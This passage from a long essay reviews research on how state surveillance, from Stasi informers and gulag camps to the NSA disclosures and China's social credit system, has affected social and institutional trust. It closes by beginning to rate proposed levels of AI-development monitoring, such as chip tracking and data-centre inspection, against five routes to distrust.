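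Each year a person had lived under communism was associated with about 2 per cent fewer memberships. When Pop-Eleches and Tucker divided communist rule into types, they found no detectable effect from years under Stalinism. The largest reduction came from years under what they call post-totalitarian rule, such as Hungary's after 1961, when repression was relatively mild and few people still believed in the ideology. Each year of childhood under such a government was associated with about 6 per cent fewer memberships. Pop-Eleches and Tucker suggest that Stalinist campaigns taught people to take part, which offset some of the damage. The severity of policing is a poor guide to how far people later withdrew, and the post-communist deficit as a whole is weak evidence about surveillance.

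Surveillance may also provoke resistance. Hager and Krakowski counted the secret-police officers who recruited and supervised informers in 297 municipalities of Upper Silesia, an industrial region of Poland, and compared these numbers with strikes by the independent trade union Solidarity in the 1980s. In their 2024 correction to *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, each additional officer was associated with 0.09 standard deviations more protest and 0.07 standard deviations less sabotage, measured by refusal to do "voluntary" work on Saturdays.

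The police may have sent more officers to restless towns. To rule this out, Hager and Krakowski used the fact that some Catholic priests agreed to spy and others did not, and that the Church decided where each priest served. This method seemed to confirm that surveillance increased protest, but their original analysis left the control variables out of one of its two stages. After the correction, the estimated effect on protest falls from 0.154 to 0.038 and is no longer distinguishable from zero, but the reduction in sabotage remains.

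Testimony from dissidents still makes the idea plausible. Hager and Krakowski analysed 62 accounts and found that anger was the emotion most closely linked with words about surveillance. Widespread suspicion could also push people to defy the regime publicly to show that they weren't informers, and one dissident went on hunger strike for this reason. About a quarter of the region's people belonged to Solidarity in 1981, so distrust among acquaintances did not prevent a mass movement. However, all this evidence comes from the regime's years in power, and none of it measures trust afterwards.

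A legacy of repression can also lead people to resist decades later. In *Roots of Courage*, Tkachenko, Zakharov and Saimassay (2026) studied opposition within Russia to the invasion of Ukraine, using records of more than 19,500 detentions of anti-war protesters and 23 rounds of opinion surveys. Municipalities closer to former gulag camps had more detentions, and their residents were more likely to tell interviewers that they opposed the war. Distrust of the state can therefore be useful when a government deserves it. This is one reason to consider damage to institutional trust separately from damage to trust between people, which is harder to see as useful.

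### How distrust could pass to people who never felt the repression

*Communist Legacies and Political Values and Behavior* (Pop-Eleches and Tucker 2011) describes six ways the communist past shapes attitudes. Two are personal experience of communist rule and of its collapse. The other four are the makeup of the population, formal institutions, informal institutions such as social networks, and the conditions, including the state of the economy, by which people judge their governments. Personal experience ends with the generation that had it, so distrust lasts longer only if parents teach it, communities keep it up, or institutions keep giving people reasons for it.

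The evidence that parents pass on distrust is the most direct. In the historian Orlando Figes's interviews, a woman who grew up under Stalin recalled her father warning that "the walls have ears" and showing the children how to listen to the neighbours through a glass. Nikolova and colleagues looked for the effects of such lessons in their survey. Among people whose families were persecuted under communism, those living near a former camp were clearly less trusting than those living further away. The same was true of people who did not answer the question about persecution. Among people who reported no family persecution, the difference was about a third as large as in persecuted families and could be due to chance.

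Alison Booth and colleagues found in 2018 that the children and grandchildren of people persecuted in the Cultural Revolution were also less trusting and less trustworthy. Noam Lupu and Leonid Peisakhin reported in 2017 that descendants of the Crimean Tatars who suffered most in Stalin's 1944 deportation were more hostile to Russia and more active in politics. Families seem to pass on specific lessons about whom to fear, and these lessons do not always make their children passive.

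Communities can also maintain a habit without much teaching at home. In a standard economic model of culture, by Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier, parents make little effort to pass on a norm that everybody around them already follows, because their children will pick it up anyway. The evidence for this route is less direct. One study found that people adopted the more equal views of women held by groups Stalin had deported to their area, which shows that neighbours can change each other's norms, but it did not measure distrust.

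Schools and memorials can revive memories of repression as well as preserve them. Tkachenko and colleagues found that opposition to the war near former camps was concentrated among younger people, who had learned about Stalin's crimes at school. People living near the camps also searched online for terms related to the repression more often around 30 October, Russia's official day of remembrance for its victims. Nikolova and colleagues, by contrast, found the clearest loss of trust among people aged 31 to 60, and no significant effect among younger or older people. Both findings can be true, since young people may learn to distrust the government without learning to distrust their neighbours. It is harder to explain why the oldest people showed no clear effect, because they were the ones who had lived near the camps when they were operating.

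Institutions may pass on trust as well as distrust. Sascha Becker and colleagues compared people on both sides of the old border of the Habsburg Empire, which collapsed in 1918 and had a reputation for honest administration. Those on the formerly Habsburg side still trust courts and police more and are less likely to pay bribes. This suggests that officials' conduct, and what people expect of it, can survive several changes of government. By the same reasoning, police and judges who keep their old methods will keep giving people reason to distrust them. Some apparent trust in government may also be caution. Arturas Rozenas and Yuri Zhukov found that Ukrainian communities with a history of Soviet repression behaved loyally when the state was strong enough to punish them and turned against it when the threat receded.

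### Doubts about persistence studies

Places near each other tend to be alike in industry, climate, dialect and many other ways. A thousand towns therefore do not provide a thousand independent pieces of evidence, and the usual statistical tests can make a coincidence look like a strong result. In 2019 the economist Morgan Kelly tested how serious this problem is, using 27 persistence studies from leading journals. Kelly replaced the historical variable in each study with artificial noise that varied gradually across the map, as real regional characteristics do. In most of the studies, the noise explained modern differences at least as well as the real history had.

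Nikolova and colleagues took some precautions against this. When they allowed for similarities between places up to about 111 kilometres apart, the uncertainty around their estimate barely changed. They also assigned imaginary camps to random respondents 10,000 times and found a significant effect on trust in only 4.6 per cent of the runs, about what chance would produce. This test is less relevant to Kelly's concern, which is about variables that form regional patterns, because random assignment scatters the camps among respondents. A more relevant check compares people only with others in the same region, across 107 regions. Trust still rises with distance from a camp, although the evidence is weaker in their simpler statistical model.

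Comparisons between whole countries are also weak because the countries may have differed from the start. Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann showed in 2020 that the regions that became East and West Germany already differed before the division. The East had a larger working class, more Communist voters and lower church attendance, and more of its women worked. About a fifth of its population then left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and they were not a random sample. This weakens Matthew Barnett's argument from Germany, which assumed that the two halves had started out alike. It also affects Pop-Eleches and Tucker's finding that East Germans belonged to about a quarter fewer organisations than West Germans.

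Whether to adjust for regional differences is not always clear either, and the result can depend on that choice. In 2020 Jonathan Homola, Miguel Pereira and Margit Tavits reported that Germans who lived closer to former Nazi concentration camps were less tolerant of outsiders and more likely to support the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland. *Historical Persistence and Nazi Legacies in Contemporary Germany* describes how Pepinsky, Sara Wallace Goodman and Conrad Ziller re-examined the data and found that the relationship disappeared once they adjusted for differences between German states. Homola and colleagues replied that most of today's states date from after the war, so adjusting for them may remove part of the effect under study.

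The studies stand up to these criticisms to different degrees. The finding on Chinese charities is the least vulnerable, because the fall appeared within each prefecture after a known date, though it may reflect caution more than distrust. The Stasi research compares neighbouring counties, which avoids confounding by broad regional patterns. The gulag study estimates the effects on trust in neighbours and the police more precisely than the effect on trust in people in general. The Spanish estimate is the most vulnerable, because it depends on differences between places over some five centuries, and many other factors might have shaped both the Inquisition's activity and modern trust. The claim that informers caused Polish protests now has little support beyond a correlation.

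All the legacy effects are modest. Nikolova and colleagues found a four-point difference in voting, and in the gulag study most people gave much the same answers wherever they lived. There is evidence that some distrust can last for two generations, but the evidence that it lasts for centuries is much weaker.

### Whether trust recovers

In a 2009 study, Helmut Rainer and Thomas Siedler used two German surveys to see whether living in a democracy restored East Germans' trust. Shortly after reunification, East Germans trusted other people less than West Germans did. More than a decade later, social trust in the East had not risen significantly. They attributed this largely to unemployment and other economic losses after 1990, which seemed to prolong distrust. They concluded that democracy raises trust only if people also do well economically.

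On this account, factory closures may explain the slow recovery better than memories of the Stasi. The two causes are hard to separate because counties with more informers also had lower wages and more unemployment after 1990. By damaging education and careers, a police state may itself contribute to the low wages and unemployment that delay recovery.

Pop-Eleches and Tucker found that the gap in civic membership between post-communist and other countries barely narrowed in the first decade after communism. They still expect post-communist countries to converge with others eventually, because the gap depends on how many years people lived under communism, and younger people lived under it for fewer years or not at all. But they say older generations may pass on some of their scepticism, as seems to have happened in Italy, Austria and West Germany after fascism.

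Evidence from the gulag is mixed on whether distrust fades. Nikolova and colleagues suggest that distrust is stronger around camps that closed in 1946 or later, which would imply that it fades with time, but their estimates for earlier and later closures are nearly identical in size and differ only in precision. The smaller effect among people under 31 could be a sign of recovery, but that estimate is also too uncertain to tell.

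### Opening the files and removing informers

New governments can also act on the distrust they inherit. In 1992, Germany gave people the right to read their Stasi files, in the hope that the truth would help victims and end rumours. Reading a file could raise or lower trust, since it might clear a friend or expose one. Many people decided not to look. Ralph Hertwig and Dagmar Ellerbrock reported in 2022 that some of them feared learning that a friend, colleague or relative had informed on them, and worried that they would find it harder to trust people afterwards. Because people chose whether to read their files, comparing readers with non-readers cannot show what reading did to trust.

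Other countries concentrated on vetting public officials for links with the old secret police, which Central Europeans call lustration. Czechoslovakia dismissed former collaborators from many positions, Hungary threatened to publish their past unless they resigned, and Poland let them stay if they admitted their past. *Lustration and Transitional Justice* (David, 2011) reports an experiment that tested these approaches with about 3,000 people in the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland in 2007. Interviewers told each person about a Mr Novak, who had secretly reported on his colleagues under communism and had recently taken a job in a government ministry. In randomly assigned versions of the story, the ministry dismissed him or kept him, he confessed or denied what he had done, and the details of his past, including his cover name, became public or stayed secret.

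Respondents then rated how much they trusted the ministry on a scale from 0 to 16. Dismissal raised the average from 5.7 to 8.6, or about 0.6 standard deviations, which is several times the size of the effects on trust in the persistence studies. Confession raised it by about 0.95 points, from 6.7 to 7.6. Publication raised it by only 0.3, which could have been chance. Dismissal was the strongest remedy in all three countries, though its effect was largest in the Czech Republic and smallest in Poland. It still raised trust after David controlled for how harshly respondents judged Mr Novak, so it did not merely please the old regime's opponents.

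The result for publication is a weak test of opening the files, because respondents in every version already knew that Mr Novak had been an informer. Somebody who opens a real file may learn a name for the first time. The story also presents his guilt as a fact, whereas actual vetting relied on records that secret policemen had kept for their own purposes, and dismissing an innocent person on such evidence might reduce trust in government. Respondents rated an imaginary ministry minutes after hearing the story. David's experiment supports removing informers as a way to rebuild confidence in public bodies, but it did not measure whether people would trust their neighbours and colleagues again.

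## Evidence from democracies and from electronic surveillance

East Germany, the Soviet Union and Mao's China had no free press to expose what the police were doing and no courts that could stop it. Elected governments have also deceived, detained and spied on people, usually members of a minority, and reporters have often found out. These cases can show whether trust suffers even where citizens have votes and lawyers. Electronic surveillance raises a separate question, which is whether trust suffers when the state can read people's messages and so has no need to recruit their friends as informers.

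### Tuskegee and Black men's use of doctors

From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service followed about 600 poor Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, to learn how untreated syphilis develops. About two-thirds of them had the disease. Doctors told them they had "bad blood", gave them meals, examinations and burial money, and withheld penicillin after it became available. The press exposed the study in 1972. *Minority Participation in Health Research* (2005) reports 28 deaths directly from syphilis, 40 infected wives and 19 children born with the disease.

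Alsan and Wanamaker (2016), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, examined whether the news drove other Black men away from doctors. They compared Black men aged 45 to 74 with white men of the same age, before and after 1972, and checked whether the gap changed more in places nearer Tuskegee. They then repeated the comparison with Black women in place of white men. They assumed that an older Black man in Alabama would identify with the victims more than a man in Ohio or a Black woman would. This design largely removes the effects of changes in Medicare or in a state's hospitals, because those would affect everyone nearby.

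Before 1972, the death rates of older Black and white men had been converging. Afterwards, Black men's death rate from chronic diseases rose by about 6 per cent relative to white men's. Close to Tuskegee the rise was more than 20 per cent, and it shrank steadily with distance. Black men near Tuskegee also saw doctors less often. Alsan and Wanamaker estimate that Black men's life expectancy at 45 fell by up to 1.5 years, about 35 per cent of the gap between Black and white men in 1980. The pattern did not appear when they repeated the analysis as if the news had broken in 1970.

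In *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment* (Econ Journal Watch, 2024), Robert Kaestner re-examined the data. He accepts that such a scandal could plausibly have caused mistrust, but concludes that the original analysis rested on unsupported assumptions and faulty methods and gives no credible evidence of extra deaths. Anything else that harmed older Black men but not Black women or white men, and was worse in the Deep South after 1972, would produce the same result under the original design. Differences in smoking are one possibility. The estimates for doctors' visits use the same three-way comparison, so they share this weakness.

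In 2005, David Wendler and colleagues reviewed 20 studies that had invited more than 70,000 people to take part and found that Black people agreed about as often as white people, despite the common belief that Tuskegee made Black Americans unwilling to join medical research. In a later survey by the Tuskegee Legacy Project, Black respondents were more afraid of being treated as guinea pigs but no less willing to participate (Claudio 2007, *Environmental Justice*). People may therefore distrust an institution and still use it. Tuskegee is also an imperfect guide to surveillance, because the scandal was mainly that doctors lied to sick men and let them go untreated, and only partly that they watched them.

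### A sham vaccination campaign in Pakistan

In the spring of 2011 the CIA wanted proof that Osama bin Laden lived in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination drive as cover for collecting DNA from the children inside. Afridi's health workers did not know the purpose, and it remains unclear whether they obtained any samples. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and The Guardian revealed the ruse in July. The Pakistani Taliban, which had long claimed that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslims, could now also cite a real case of a vaccination drive used for spying.

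*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) measured the effect using records of 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012 in 115 districts. Pakistani parents usually decide on the first polio dose within three months of a birth, so the study treated children born after July 2011 as fully exposed to the news and children born more than three months before it as unexposed. The economists then compared how vaccination changed between the two groups in districts with more and less support for Islamist parties, because they expected Taliban propaganda to reach and persuade more parents where those parties were popular.

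Vaccination rates fell by 23 to 39 per cent in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support, relative to districts at the 10th. Districts with one standard deviation more Islamist support also had about 0.8 more polio cases, which doubled the average number. Vaccinators ran campaigns equally often in both kinds of district, so vaccination fell mainly because parents refused. Parents also took sick children to formal doctors less often and to informal ones more often. Vaccination rates fell more for girls, which fits the rumour about sterilisation.

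These estimates rely less on what people tell interviewers than most research on trust does, because the economists counted a vaccination only if the interviewer saw it on the child's card. However, the estimates can't separate the effects of the ruse from those of the propaganda that exploited it. They also don't show how far vaccination fell in Pakistan as a whole, because they compare districts with each other.

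The damage can also be narrower. In 1996 the drug company Pfizer tested a new drug on 200 children during an epidemic in a mostly Muslim part of Nigeria, and 11 of them died. Archibong and Annan (2021), in *‘We Are Not Guinea Pigs’*, found that Muslim mothers vaccinated their later children less after the deaths became public in 2000, but otherwise used health care as before. The reaction was stronger among educated mothers.

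In both countries, parents avoided a service that had nothing to do with the original wrong. In Pakistan, an intelligence agency's deception drove patients away from the health service, which is a reason to worry about any inspection system that spies could use as cover.

### Japanese American internment

In 1942 the US government sent about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, to camps in the interior. *The Political Consequences of Ethnically Targeted Incarceration* (Komisarchik, Sen and Velez, 2022) uses a survey of 4,153 Japanese Americans conducted between 1962 and 1968. The government had detained 67 per cent of them, another 18 per cent had a detained relative, and the remaining 15 per cent had neither experience.

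Former detainees rated their interest in politics 0.13 points lower on a scale from 0 to 3. That is about 0.16 standard deviations, a little more than the estimated effects of Stasi informers and gulag camps on trust. Respondents who had a detained relative but were not detained themselves rated theirs 0.18 points lower. Komisarchik and colleagues call the decrease large, although it is only about 4 to 6 per cent of the scale. Former detainees were not clearly more distrustful of government than people the government had left alone.

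Length of detention was more strongly associated with distrust. With each additional year in a camp, former detainees were 4.2 percentage points more likely to say that people in government don't care about the average person's problems. The difference between people held for four years or more and those held for less than one was about 17 points. Komisarchik and colleagues do not claim that longer detention caused this difference. The authorities released some prisoners early, many of them young people going to university, and required them to promise to adopt American customs and not to live among other Japanese Americans, so people who stayed until the end may have differed from the start.

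Comparing the camps gives better evidence, because the army mostly sent families wherever there was room. Former prisoners of camps where some detainees had demonstrated against the staff were 8 percentage points more likely to distrust the government than those from other camps. Guard towers and the use of force by soldiers made no consistent difference. Komisarchik and colleagues infer that conflict among the prisoners did more damage than the severity of the guards. But only three of the ten main camps had such demonstrations, so anything else those three had in common could explain the result.

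The conflicts had much to do with informing. At Manzanar, in California, many prisoners suspected leaders of the Japanese American Citizens League, which favoured cooperation, of passing names to the FBI. In December 1942 masked men beat one of them, and soldiers fired on the crowd that gathered after an arrest, killing two people. The prisoners' suspicion resembles the kind the Stasi spread, though it arose in a prison camp. The survey analysis does not cover trust in other people, so it can't show whether the suspicion lasted.

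Japanese Americans did not permanently withdraw from public life either. They have since had some of the highest rates of voter registration and turnout among Asian American groups. Many children of detainees joined a campaign for redress, and in 1988 Congress apologised and approved a payment of 20,000 dollars to each survivor.

### Muslim communities after 2001

After the attacks of September 2001, the New York Police Department set up a unit to map where Muslims lived, ate and prayed. Plain-clothes officers listened to conversations in cafés, and paid informers reported on sermons and student groups. The Associated Press exposed the programme in 2011. A senior officer testified the next year that the unit's reports had led to no terrorism investigations during his time in charge, and the department closed the unit in 2014.

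Among the democratic cases, the New York Police Department's surveillance of Muslims comes closest to the Stasi's method, but the evidence on its effects is thin. In *Mapping Muslims*, a 2013 report by civil rights groups, 57 interviewees described avoiding political talk and suspecting newcomers and converts. The groups were campaigning against the programme and interviewed people they could reach, so the report is evidence that some people had these experiences, but not of how common they were. In a 2007 study by Dawinder Sidhu, about 8 per cent of some 300 Muslim Americans said they had changed how they used the internet because they thought the government was watching.

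In 2009, before the exposure, Tom Tyler, Stephen Schulhofer and Aziz Huq interviewed 300 Muslims in New York about their willingness to help the police prevent terrorism. Their willingness depended largely on whether they thought the police treated Muslims fairly and made policy fairly. Because the survey was done only once, it can't establish the direction of cause. People who already trusted the police may have judged them more kindly.

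Informers can undermine the cooperation they are supposed to replace. In 2006, for example, the FBI sent an informer, Craig Monteilh, into mosques in Orange County, California, where he posed as a convert and talked about violence. Worshippers reported him to the FBI and obtained a restraining order against him. When his role became public in 2009, they learned that the FBI, which they had trusted with their warning, had sent him.

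National surveys suggest milder effects. In 2011 the Pew Research Center found that about half of Muslim Americans thought government anti-terrorism policies singled them out for extra surveillance, yet 56 per cent were satisfied with the country's direction, up from 38 per cent in 2007. The change of president probably explains much of the rise. Nobody appears to have compared trust in American neighbourhoods with more and fewer informers, as economists did in East Germany.

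### Searching and reading after the NSA disclosures

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk and obtained users' data from companies including Google through a programme called PRISM. The news broke suddenly, so researchers could compare people's behaviour before and after it.

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2014) used Google Trends, an index of search terms' popularity, to collect weekly data on 282 terms throughout 2013 in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. Independent raters had judged whether each term might get a person into trouble with the government or embarrass them in front of a friend. In a letter that Wittes (2014) published as *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker wrote that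 American searches for terms that might interest the government fell by about 5 per cent, and that users in the other countries, on average, also searched less for personally sensitive terms such as "eating disorder".

Some headlines said Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, which StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called a wild exaggeration of a small but definite change. Some of the decline may also have been interest returning to normal after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, which sent many people looking for information about terrorism and explosives.

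Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, tested the effect on Wikipedia, using monthly views of 48 articles on terrorism-related subjects such as car bombs and the Taliban from January 2012 to August 2014. Views fell by a fifth to a third after June 2013, depending on the calculation. They had been rising before the disclosures and declined afterwards, which suggests more than a brief scare. Articles he tracked on other subjects did not show the same drop. The Intercept (2016) quoted him as saying that deterring people from reading about terrorism was "a real threat to proper democratic debate". However, news interest in terrorism was also falling for other reasons, and it is impossible to tell from view counts why any particular reader stayed away.

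In a 2016 experiment, Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 255 people a fictional Facebook post about American air strikes and reminded some of them that the government monitors the internet. The reminder made people less willing to express opinions they thought were unpopular, mainly if they considered the surveillance justified. She assigned the reminder at random, so her experiment provides the evidence of causation that the search data lack. But she measured only what people said they would do, and only a few minutes after the reminder.

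In *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2021), Tucker reviews this research and concludes that mass digital surveillance has a meaningful chilling effect, even though it is less visible than older methods. Penney argues in his 2025 book *Chilling Effects* that surveillance makes people conform as well as keep quiet. D'Acunto and colleagues drew much the same conclusion about East Germans' savings and opinions.

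Trust in government, however, barely moved. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who trusted the federal government always or most of the time was 26 per cent in January 2013, 19 per cent that October, during a government shutdown, and 24 per cent in February 2014. These changes are hard to attribute to Snowden, and trust was already so low that it had little room to fall. Approval of the surveillance itself did fall, from 50 per cent of Americans in July 2013 to 40 per cent the following January.

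The reaction was stronger in Germany, where the state involved was foreign. The share of Germans who believed that the US government respected its own people's freedoms fell from 81 per cent in 2013 to 58 per cent in 2014. German internet users' mistrust of how governments and companies handle data rose by nine percentage points between 2011 and 2013, but only a minority said they had changed how they managed their own data. Neither the search studies nor these polls measured whether people trusted each other less. There is little reason to expect that they did, because the surveillance did not rely on neighbours informing on each other.

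### Surveillance that people support

Citizens often welcome surveillance. In a New York Times and CBS poll after the Boston bombing, 78 per cent of Americans thought cameras in public places were a good idea. Britain began installing cameras on a large scale in the 1990s, and the share of Britons who say most people can be trusted rose from about 30 per cent around 2000 to 46 per cent in 2022. Since 1968, Denmark has given every resident a number that links their tax, health and other official records. Around three-quarters of Danes trust most people, one of the highest shares in the world.

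These comparisons show that broad data collection can coexist with high trust, but not that it is harmless. British trust might have risen faster without cameras, and trusting people may be more willing to give the state their data. Still, Denmark's high trust is strong evidence against the claim that all systematic monitoring destroys social trust.

China's social credit system is a collection of national, provincial and municipal schemes that reward or punish people and firms for their conduct. In a 2018 online survey of about 2,200 Chinese internet users, Genia Kostka found that 80 per cent approved of the system and 1 per cent disapproved. Many thought it could reduce distrust by making businesses and strangers behave more honestly.

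Part of this support seems to come from people knowing little about the system, according to research that Turha, Vrhovec and Bernik (2024) cite in *State surveillance in the digital age*. In an experiment by Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao, telling Chinese students how the state could use social credit for repression reduced their support for it. Turha and colleagues asked 147 Slovenian social media users what they thought of a similar register. People who considered it useful liked it more, and people who worried about data collection thought it less useful. The respondents volunteered through Facebook and Instagram, so they don't represent Slovenians or Europeans in general.

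Survey answers in China may also be dishonest. Researchers can estimate how dishonest with a list experiment, which asks people only how many statements on a list they agree with, so nobody has to reveal their view on any one of them. One random group sees several harmless statements, and a second group sees the same list plus a sensitive one, such as a statement of support for the government. The difference between the groups' average counts gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg ran a list experiment with Chinese internet users in 2019 and found that direct questions overstated support for the regime by about 25 percentage points.

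If Kostka's figure were inflated as much, a majority would still approve. But the error could be larger for a question about surveillance than for one about the government in general, and it is hardest to correct in places under the heaviest surveillance. In Xinjiang the authorities combined cameras, phone inspections and a central police database with mass detention, and sent officials to stay in Uyghur families' homes. No outside researcher can run an honest survey there. Surveys in democracies have similar but smaller gaps. The US Public Health Service, which had run the Tuskegee study, also sponsored the health survey that Alsan and Wanamaker used, so the most suspicious men may have refused to answer it.

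Martin Beraja and colleagues found in 2023 that local governments in China bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and that protest was then less likely to recur. This is strong evidence of control, but it doesn't show whether people became more content or more afraid.

Outside politics, monitoring can help people cooperate. Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld studied 49 groups in Ethiopia that managed shared forests. Groups with more members who were willing to cooperate as long as others did spent more time patrolling, and their forests were in better condition. Members watched for illegal felling under rules the group had accepted, and they could see who was patrolling.

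In a laboratory experiment published in 2006, Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld found the opposite reaction to control from above. One player decided how much money to pass to a second player, who could either leave the choice free or set a small minimum. Most people gave less when the second player set a minimum, because they took it as a sign of distrust. Neither experiment involved a state, and the sums in the laboratory were small. Together, the two experiments suggest that people's response depends partly on whether the rules are their own.

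### How long the effects lasted

Researchers have followed the betrayals for much longer than the electronic surveillance. The table gives the time between each event and the last measurement.

| Event | Outcome | Time to last measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Tuskegee disclosure, 1972 | Doctors' visits; deaths | 5 years; 15 years |
| Internment, 1942 to 1946 | Political interest, distrust of government | About 16 to 22 years after the last camp closed |
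| Exposure of the CIA ruse, 2011 | Child vaccination | About 2 years |
| NSA disclosures, 2013 | Google searches; Wikipedia views | About 6 months; 14 months |

The studies of searches and Wikipedia views covered short periods, so the effects may have lasted beyond the period studied. Wikipedia views were still declining when Penney's data ended. A longer series would have been harder to interpret, because wars, attacks and new laws also change what people look up. Electronic surveillance may have made people more cautious in a lasting way that nobody has measured, or it may have had no lasting effect.

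The damage to trust from the betrayals can be expected to last longer than the damage from online surveillance. Men at Tuskegee lost their health, and the internees lost years of freedom and often their farms and businesses, while few people know of any penalty they suffered because of a Google search. Even serious contact with the state can affect the people around someone only briefly. Ariel White found in 2019 that people voted less after a member of their household went to jail, but that this did not last.

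The Pakistani case also shows that people can regain confidence and lose it again. Polio cases there peaked at 306 in 2014, when Taliban bans kept vaccinators out of tribal areas. Vaccination teams recruited clerics and carried religious rulings in favour of the vaccine, and by 2017 there were 8 cases. In 2019 a false rumour spread in Peshawar that the vaccine had made schoolchildren ill. Many parents refused the vaccine, and there were 147 cases that year. Nobody has measured whether memories of the CIA's campaign made that rumour easier to believe.

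## Which kinds of AI monitoring resemble the harmful cases

Most of the governments that damaged trust did so in several ways at once. Five recur in the historical cases: betrayal by acquaintances, punishment for ordinary conduct, official deception that later came to light, false accusation, and the message that a person is not trusted. A form of AI monitoring resembles those cases more closely the more of these it would involve and the more people it would affect.

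### Five routes from surveillance to distrust

Betrayal has the closest link to social trust. It requires someone inside a person's circle who passes on what others say in confidence. Stasi informers were friends or colleagues of the people they reported on, so anyone who heard of one had a reason to doubt their other friends and colleagues. An openly identified inspector can be a nuisance, but people know who they are talking to, so they don't confide in one by mistake.

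Fear of punishment makes people wary of each other when the offence is something most of them do, such as joking about the leadership. Laws against narrow, clearly defined offences cause less wariness, because most people know they haven't broken them. A vague offence can therefore do more harm than a severe penalty. East Germany combined fear of punishment with betrayal by making it a crime not to denounce a fellow citizen.

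Deception mainly damages trust in institutions, and it can do this even when officials watch very few people. The CIA's sham vaccination drive covered only part of one Pakistani city, but parents in other districts then refused vaccines from health workers who had not deceived anyone.

False accusations are likely wherever officials act on tips or ambiguous signs, including in democracies. From 2018 to 2022, for example, the US Justice Department's China Initiative looked for economic spies and also prosecuted academics for failing to disclose links with Chinese institutions. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. Yu Xie and colleagues then surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers, 42 per cent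 were afraid to conduct research and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Frightened people may have been more likely to answer, so these shares could be too high. The survey still shows that a few dozen prosecutions can frighten many people who were never under investigation.

The message of distrust is the mildest of the five but the hardest to avoid, because even open and honest monitoring can convey it. Economists have studied it in experiments.

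### The hidden costs of control

In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Kosfeld and Falk (2006) ran the laboratory game in which most people gave less once another player set a minimum. The giver (the agent) had 120 points, and the other player (the principal) received two points for each one the agent gave. Agents decided in advance how much they would give with and without the minimum.

| Minimum the principal could impose | Average transfer when free | Average transfer when controlled |
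|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 points | 26.7 | 25.4 |

Selfish agents gave more under control because they had to. With a low minimum, this gain was much smaller than the loss from agents who resented control. With a minimum of 20 points, the gain and loss nearly cancelled out.

Later experiments found a weaker effect. *Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2011) repeated the low and medium versions four times with 476 people. It also found hidden costs, but they were usually too small to outweigh the benefits of control. They did outweigh the benefits among another 228 people who received a flat fee whatever they chose. People may therefore express more resentment of control when doing so costs them nothing, which is a reason for caution about surveys that ask how they would react to being monitored. Outside the laboratory,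 *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?* (Landry, Lange and colleagues) found little support for such costs in data from nearly 3,000 households.

Another field experiment did find them. Herz and Zihlmann (2024), in *Adverse effects of control?*, hired people on Amazon's online job market to extract information from photographs of lacrosse matches, and let them skip any photograph they declared unreadable. After a first round, the economists told a randomly chosen group that a computer would count their skips, and that anyone who skipped more than 8 out of 20 photographs would lose their pay. The group's average output fell by 5.5 per cent relative to workers without the rule. Among workers who had put in the most time before the rule, it fell by 8.7 per cent, and on the hardest third of the photographs by 20.5 per cent.

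This pattern matters for AI because researchers tend to be motivated people doing hard tasks. But coding photographs for a dollar is very different from research, and Herz and Zihlmann deliberately chose a rule that lazy workers could easily evade. An AI inspection regime would presumably be designed to be harder to evade.

These experiments measure effort, which is only indirectly related to trust. *Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025) measured trust itself. In this online experiment, 244 workers moved sliders, and in some rounds they earned nothing unless they reached a minimum score. Each worker then played a trust game with their manager. Control did not reduce the workers' output, and it raised output when a human manager imposed it. But workers who had been controlled were less likely to send the manager any money in the trust game,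 whether a person or an algorithm had decided to impose the control. Among all workers, the average amount sent did not change significantly. The experiment tested trust in the manager who benefited from the work, so it doesn't show whether control makes people more suspicious of strangers.

The reaction also depends on the purpose and target of the control. *Legitimacy of Control* (Schnedler and Vadovic, 2011) reports that fewer people reacted badly when control prevented selfishness or theft. An earlier version of the study also reported weaker negative reactions when the control was not aimed at one particular person. A chip register that covers every large owner would meet the latter condition, but interviews with a list of named former researchers would not, even if the researchers agreed that the danger was real.

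People used to freedom may react more strongly to control. *State Coercion and Control Aversion* (Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer, 2020) reports a similar game, run online in 2011 with 721 Germans, mostly university graduates. Those who had grown up in West Germany punished control more than those from the East. The difference was significant only among people born before 1980, so younger East Germans had apparently not inherited their parents' tolerance of control. The people who had lived under the Stasi resented control less, which also suggests that such resentment explains little of the distrust the Stasi left behind. If the finding applies to AI, the message of distrust would do more harm in California than in a country where people expect officials to check on them.

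### How the five levels compare

The ratings below are judgements based on how each proposal would work, because nobody has measured how any of them affects trust. They describe how strongly each level would expose the people it covers to each route, not how much it would affect society as a whole.

| Level | People exposed | Betrayal | Punishment for ordinary conduct | Deception | False accusation | Message of distrust |
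|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tracking chips | Firms that own chips | None | None | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| 2. Company reporting | Cloud customers; with job logs, researchers and users of AI | None | Weak; moderate with job logs | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
| 3. Inspecting data centres | Company staff; users if inspectors can read traffic | Weak | Weak | Moderate; strong if traffic is readable | Weak | Moderate |
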